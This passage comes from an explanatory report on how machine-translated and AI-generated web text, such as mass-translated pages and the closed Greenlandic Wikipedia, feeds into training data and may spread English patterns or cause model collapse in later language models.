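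The change would also have to last after new models stop overusing the construction. If speakers then drop it, as many seem to have dropped "delve", the borrowing was temporary. It has become part of the language if teenagers keep using it and no longer notice that it was ever unusual. This takes years to observe. Bodies that already commission studies of usage, such as the Council for German Orthography, would be well placed to do it if they included sentence structure as well as spelling.

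The picture game could answer part of the question much sooner. The chatbot would describe the pictures in German to native speakers. For half of them it would say *Der Mann hat im Garten einen Brief gelesen*, with the second part of the verb at the end. For the other half it would say *Der Mann hat einen Brief gelesen im Garten*, which puts the place last, as English does in "The man has read a letter in the garden". Both groups would then describe new pictures, once straight away and again a month later. If the second group still put the place last more often than the first after a month, they would have picked up an English structure from the chatbot's German.

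## Translated text on the web and the training of later models

A chatbot's phrasing can spread into later German text even if no reader adopts it. People publish the chatbot's text online, and developers collect it with other web text and train the next model on it. Machine translations entered training data this way first, because websites were publishing them in bulk years before ChatGPT. Whether this does much harm depends on how much of the text in a language comes from machines and what a model learns from it.

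### Sentences that turn up in many languages

Websites rarely label machine-translated pages, so Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, used the number of languages in which the same sentence appears as an indirect sign. A company that pays human translators will usually order a few languages, but a program can add thirty more at almost no cost.

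Thompson and colleagues started from ccMatrix, a collection of sentence pairs taken from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. A program had converted every sentence into a vector and paired sentences in different languages whose vectors lay close together. The researchers then joined pairs that shared a sentence into groups. For example, "hello" and Spanish *hola* are one pair and "hello" and Portuguese *olá* another, so together they form a group of three. The resulting groups contained 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

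| Languages in the group | Groups (millions) | Sentences (millions) | Estimated translation quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,368 | 2,736 | 74.5 |
| 3–4 | 573 | 1,895 | 72.7 |
| 5–7 | 177 | 1,004 | 70.4 |
| 8 or more | 70 | 745 | 68.3 |

Thompson and colleagues scored quality with a program that predicts how people would rate a translation. Larger groups had lower scores in all eight translation directions they checked, and also when they compared sentences of similar length. They take this as strong evidence that machines produced most of the large groups.

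A group normally contains at most one original. There are about 2.19 billion groups and 6.38 billion sentences, so at least 4.19 billion of the sentences, or 66%, must be translations by a person or a machine. In groups of eight or more languages the minimum is 91%. (Short phrases such as "Thank you" are an exception, since people write them independently in every language.)

These shares apply only to sentences that have a counterpart in another language. In the crawls, 9.4% of all English sentences and 17.5% of all French sentences had one, counting originals as well as translations. So most French web text is not translated, at least by this measure. The problem looks much worse in small languages. The average group size was 8.6 for the ten languages with the least text, compared with 4.0 for the ten with the most. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation makes up a large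 fraction of all web text in the smaller languages, though they can't calculate a percentage with this method.

They also found signs that English is the usual source. Linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic, and "conversation and opinion" accounted for 22.5% of those with a translation in only one other language and 40.1% of those that appeared in eight or more languages. When the researchers searched the web for a sample of the sentences in eight or more languages, they mostly found low-quality articles on subjects like six tips for new boat owners. Nothing suggested that the articles had been translated into English, so they were probably written in English and machine-translated into the other languages, most likely to earn money from advertising.

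The crawls date from December 2017 to February 2020, so the figures don't cover chatbot output. They may also be somewhat too high because Common Crawl finds new pages by following links, and translated versions of a page often link to one another.

### Yiddish and English since then

Yiddish has about a million speakers and a rich printed literature, but little of it is on the web. In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) sorted the Yiddish pages in mC4, a standard collection of web text, by origin. mC4 is a filtered version of Common Crawl in 101 languages and was used to train the multilingual model mT5. The researchers identified many of the translations by their web addresses, which showed that the Yiddish page was one of many automatic versions of the same site.

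| Yiddish pages in mC4 | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| From known Yiddish sources | 60,587 | 42.2% |
| Machine-translated | 42,765 | 29.8% |
| Hebrew filed as Yiddish by mistake | 31,485 | 21.9% |
| Other | 8,871 | 6.2% |

Without the misfiled Hebrew, the machine-translated share rises to 38%. This is a minimum because automatic translations with ordinary web addresses would go undetected.

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2026) ran Pangram's AI-text detector on almost half a million English pages from Common Crawl. In a sample of 10,000 pages collected in July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third. The detector also flagged about 1% of .com pages from early 2021, which gives an idea of its false positive rate.

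Pew's figure measures AI writing in English, not translation. A detector of this kind may well miss machine translations, since Pangram's scores fell when Russell and colleagues machine-translated newspaper articles. Still, the cheap English articles that site owners used to translate into dozens of languages now cost almost nothing to write, and a chatbot can write the foreign version directly. The AI share in other languages could be higher than in English, as it was in the American newspapers that Russell and colleagues audited, or lower, and Pew's figure isn't enough to tell which.

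### The Greenlandic Wikipedia

The problem is most serious in languages where almost all the available training text is translated. *FineWeb2* (2025), a web corpus covering 1,868 combinations of language and script, has at least 10,000 documents for only 203 of them. Its makers inspected the text in more than 500 languages and found many collections that consisted almost entirely of the Bible and Wikipedia. The Bible is a translation in all but a few languages, so any original text in these collections would come mainly from Wikipedia.

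Small Wikipedias are a poor source of text originally written in their languages. Volunteers usually translate articles from English and rarely from a language like Hausa. About nine in ten Hausa Wikipedia articles link to an equivalent in another language, which is consistent with mass translation, but an article originally written in Hausa would also have such a link if its subject were well known.

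Machine translation contributed to the closure of the Wikipedia edition in Greenlandic, a language with roughly 60,000 speakers. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* reproduces the decision of Wikimedia's Language Committee to close the edition in September 2025. Only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades, and most articles were short or unintelligible. Machine translation, at first from experimental Greenlandic systems and later from tools such as Google Translate, had often produced nonsense. The only active administrator, who had studied Greenlandic academically, had to find and delete this text. The committee decided that the site risked harming the language and moved the remaining articles to the Incubator, where Wikimedia keeps trial editions.

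According to Eurac Research's *Greenland*, much of the site's text came from people who didn't speak Greenlandic. Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the site, found pages that looked Greenlandic to outsiders but contained meaningless words and absurd facts. The article describes the danger as a "doom loop", in which bad translations become training text for systems that then translate badly.

Closing the Greenlandic Wikipedia stops new nonsense there but does not remove the old pages from crawls that developers already have. A model trained on those pages learns incorrect Greenlandic. German and Swedish readers complain about a different problem, fluent translationese, which is grammatically correct but can lead a model to use some words and structures too often or too rarely. Nonsense words are easier to spot, but only if a speaker checks the text.

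### English learned from 24 languages

Translated text on the web does no harm if models learn the same thing from it as from original text. In *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, Kunz tested whether they do. The experiment used English as the target language because English has plentiful original text for a control and good tests of grammar. Google's Gemma 3 27B had translated web pages from 24 languages into English. Kunz trained a separate small model of 125 million parameters on the translations from each language, and a control model on pages from an English web corpus.

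The two relevant measures are perplexity on English web pages and accuracy on BLiMP. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. BLiMP is a set of English sentence pairs in which one sentence has a grammatical error, scored in the same way as the Swedish pairs. The table shows a selection of the models trained on 1 GB of text.

| Original language of the training text | Perplexity, web pages | Perplexity, Wikinews | Grammar accuracy |
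|---|---|---|---|
| English (control) | 15.25 | 11.75 | 75.44% |
| Swedish | 20.96 | 14.21 | 74.37% |
| Tamil | 25.19 | 14.09 | 73.49% |
| Arabic | 23.53 | 13.53 | 70.89% |
| Javanese | 24.68 | 15.40 | 68.95% |

The control model had the lowest perplexity on every kind of text, and at this size no model trained on translations matched its grammar. But the gap on web pages is exaggerated because the control's training text comes from the same corpus as the test pages. The Swedish-trained model's perplexity was 21% above the control's on Wikinews, compared with 37% on web pages.

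Some of the remaining gap comes from subject matter. Telugu pages translated into English are still about people in Telugu-speaking India, and a 10 MB sample of them contained 45,654 personal names, compared with 24,694 in the English sample. A model trained on text about different people will predict American web pages badly even if its English is flawless. A cleaner control would be to translate English pages into Telugu and back, so that only the wording changed.

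The grammar scores depend much less on subject matter, and they vary systematically with the source language. Kunz compared them with a measure of how similar each language's syntax is to that of English. With 1 GB of training text, the correlation was 0.61 overall and 0.74 for subject-verb agreement. With 100 MB there was no relationship, and the Swedish-trained model scored slightly above the control. Tamil came second among the translated sources despite being very unlike English, so similarity explains only part of the differences.

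Models trained on translations from similar languages were also better at predicting each other's training text. The correlation was weak, about 0.23 to 0.25, but it supports Koppel and Ordan's idea that translationese has dialects. Features of the source language remain in the translated text and in the models trained on it.

Gemma made all 24 translations, so some of what they share may be Gemma's own style. In the 100 MB samples, the original English had about 836,000 different words, and the English translated from Swedish had about 510,000. Some of that loss of variety would probably appear in anything Gemma wrote.

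The concern on the web is translation in the opposite direction, out of English. Kunz expects stronger effects there because translation systems write better English than Estonian or Zulu, which makes the English results closer to a best case. The source language should still leave its mark, and in most languages that mark would be an English one. The 1-point loss for Swedish suggests that German or Swedish models would learn few outright errors from translated English. But a grammar test can't detect overuse of a correct construction, which Valentini and colleagues found in German. A language close to English may suffer fewer errors but more unnoticed interference. It's unclear whether any of this holds for models a thousand times larger.

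### How a loop could form

Put together, these findings suggest the following sequence, with Icelandic as the example:

1. A model trained mostly on English learns to translate into Icelandic, with some English patterns left in.
2. Site owners use it to publish Icelandic versions of English pages.
3. Crawlers collect the pages, and the filters of corpus builders let some of them through.
4. The next model learns Icelandic partly from these pages, including the English patterns.
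5. People use that model to translate and write more pages, and the sequence starts again.

Counts of web text provide good evidence for the second and third steps. Kunz's experiment supports the fourth for small models, and Samuel and colleagues found a similar loss of fluency when they fine-tuned a Norwegian model on translated answers. The fifth step is the weakest, because the new model needn't repeat the old one's faults. Much of the translation now on the web comes from systems that are poor by current standards, and Marmonier and colleagues found that the best recent models translate almost as freely as professionals. If each model translates better than the text it learned from, the loop weakens with each generation.

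### A toy calculation

All the numbers in this calculation are invented. Suppose a corpus in a small language has 100 million words, 30 million of them machine-translated. Before each new generation of models, the web adds 50 million words, half from people and half from machines, and nobody filters anything.

share after *n* generations = (30 + 25*n*) / (100 + 50*n*)

The share rises from 30% to 37% after one generation, 42% after three and 47% after ten. It approaches but never passes 50%, the machines' share of new text. If people stop writing online and machines supply all 50 million new words, the share reaches 53% after one generation, 72% after three and 88% after ten, and continues towards 100%. Whether the share levels off below 100% therefore depends on how much people keep writing.

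The strength of the English influence can also grow or settle. Take a construction that copies English and competes with a native one. Human writers choose it 20% of the time. Each model reproduces the mix in its training text and adds 5 points, because of its English-centred processing or for any other reason. If *s* is the share of training text written by the previous model, then

new model's rate = (1 − *s*) × 20% + *s* × (previous model's rate) + 5%

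| Machine share of training text | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 5 | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25.0% | 26.5% | 27.0% | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| 70% | 25.0% | 28.5% | 31.0% | 33.9% | 36.7% |
| 100% | 25.0% | 30.0% | 35.0% | 45.0% | No limit below 100% |

Model 1 learns only from human text. The final level is 20% + 5% / (1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of machine text, so a 30% share raises the original 5-point excess over 20% to about 7 points, and a 70% share raises it to about 17. The level keeps rising without settling only if machine text completely replaces human text.

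The 5 points matter as much as the share, and if developers halve them, the final excess halves too. The calculation also assumes that human writers stay at 20%. If they took up the construction from chatbots, as speakers briefly took up "delve", human text would no longer keep the figure down.

### When generated text replaces human text

Researchers use the term "model collapse" for what happens when models train on the output of earlier models and get steadily worse. Rare things go first. Suppose an idiom appears once in a million words and a model reproduces that rate exactly. The chance that a sample of 100,000 words from the model doesn't contain the idiom is

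(1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 90%

A later model trained only on that sample will most likely have no examples of the idiom to learn from. Common words survive, but the language becomes slightly less varied with each generation of models. Kunz found a similar pattern in Swedish models, which kept their grammar after fine-tuning but lost part of their preference for idioms.

The most dramatic results come from experiments that replaced human text, so that each model learned only from its predecessor's output (the bottom row of the table above). When researchers keep the human text and add generated text to it, performance gets somewhat worse and then levels off. German is in this second situation because it has centuries of books and a large population that writes every day. Greenlandic web text could come close to the first, where generated text replaces human text. Sample size also matters.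 In 10 million words, the same idiom would be missing less than once in 20,000 tries.

Model collapse is different from English influence. A chain of models trained only on German could collapse into monotonous German without a single calque. Text translated from English can push a model toward English structures within one generation of training.

### What translated text is good for

Developers also translate English text on purpose. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) used open translation systems to translate about 100 billion tokens of high-quality English web pages into 36 languages, producing 4.8 trillion tokens in all. The translations contain 182 times as much Maltese text as the largest comparable collection of ordinary web pages, and 153 times as much Irish text.

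Researchers trained models of about 2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, some on translations and some on HPLT 2.0, a corpus gathered directly from the web. Averaged over Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on translations reached the other models' final test score after about 28 billion tokens. At 100 billion tokens, they scored about 15% higher. The researchers trained each model only once, so small differences are unreliable, but this one is large.

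The result does not clearly show that translation is better than original text. The English pages had passed a strict quality filter, so the comparison is partly between good pages and average ones, as Idahl and colleagues acknowledge. The corpus used as original text also contains some machine-generated content. Its makers explain in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) that they removed only a limited amount because it is difficult to detect.

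Many multilingual benchmarks started in English, and Idahl and colleagues found that typical test questions tended to be closer to the translated documents than to the web documents. Multiple-choice tests also miss differences in language quality. Models trained on text from three translation systems had almost identical scores on the Swedish tests, although people had rated one of those systems much lower than another in seven other languages. A language model judging fluency did find differences between the systems, and it rated the models trained on translations as no less fluent than those trained on web text. This is only partly reassuring, because language models often preferred literal Swedish in the tests by Kunz and colleagues.

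The result reversed on Norwegian tasks about idioms and local knowledge, where the models trained on original Norwegian did better in both written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk. This is the most useful finding for the question of English influence. A translated page about photosynthesis contains much the same facts as the original, but English pages don't contain Norwegian idioms to translate. Idahl and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of text contribute different things, which supports mixing them.

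*Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* cites earlier experiments with similar results. Adding text translated from English helped models in Indian languages, but training on text translated into English gave worse grammar judgements than training on original English. A language with little text gains from almost any addition, whereas English already has plenty.

### Translating in the "wrong" direction

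Professional translators normally work into the language they know best. A machine that turns English pages into Hausa does the opposite, translating from its strongest language into a weak one. The mistakes and English patterns all end up in the Hausa text, which the next model is supposed to learn from. Some researchers therefore call this the wrong direction and recommend translating from the smaller language into the larger one, if translation is necessary at all.

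The advice works well for parallel text, which pairs sentences with their translations. If the Hausa is original and the English is a translation, a system learning to write Hausa can imitate real Hausa. The advice also works well for tests, where bad Hausa arguably does more harm than in training, because a model can average out some noise but a flawed test skews the results for every model. Katz and colleagues built a Yiddish test this way, pairing 5,287 sentences that native speakers wrote in Yiddish with English versions. The usual alternative, FLORES+, started with English sentences.

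But translating Hausa into English produces no additional Hausa. A developer who follows the advice can still have too little text to pretrain on, so the advice doesn't make projects like *MultiSynt/MT* unnecessary. Because such a corpus is labeled, anyone can leave it out or limit its share of their training data, but text that a model trained on it later writes for the web will carry no label.

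### Original text and filters

Katz and colleagues collected original Yiddish instead. Their corpus has 915 million words, 723 million of them from scanned books in the Yiddish Book Center's digital library, most of which date from the past hundred years. The rest comes from forums, news sites and other sources, and includes present-day usage that old books lack. They then continued training Llama 3.1 8B on this text, mixing in some English so that the model would keep its general abilities. The training took about 207 hours on a single graphics processor.

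The resulting model beat open models of similar size across the Yiddish tests. It also used more natural vocabulary and word forms, with fewer signs of translation and less German influence than general-purpose models. Yiddish is a Germanic language, so the large language that influences generated Yiddish is not necessarily English. Adding German, Hebrew, Polish or Russian to the training text brought only small and inconsistent gains.

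Few languages have a digital library ready to train on, and book text raises questions of permission that people who crawl the web have mostly ignored. Filtering web text is easier. Thompson and colleagues propose discarding sentences that appear in many languages, and builders of another corpus told them that simple rules for spotting common translation plug-ins removed most of their parallel text in small languages. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026), which covers a set of South Slavic corpora, calls inspection by native speakers crucial because more and more of the web is automatically generated.

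Even an imperfect filter can greatly reduce the share of machine-made text. In the toy corpus, 105 million of 250 million words were machine-made after three generations. A filter that caught 80% of them and wrongly discarded 5% of the human text would leave 21 million machine-made words and about 138 million human ones, reducing the machine-made share from 42% to 13%.

Some common tools for preparing training data can favour translated text. The program that paired sentences for ccMatrix favours machine translations, scoring them about 3 points closer to their source than human ones. Sentences that exist in many languages are also easier for a model to predict, at least in English, so a quality filter that keeps predictable text would tend to keep them.

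Current methods catch mass translation, in which one page exists in thirty versions, but miss an article that a chatbot wrote directly in German, because it has no counterpart in another language and its web address looks like any other. If site owners move from translating to generating, as the English figures suggest, corpus builders will have to rely more on sources whose authors they know.
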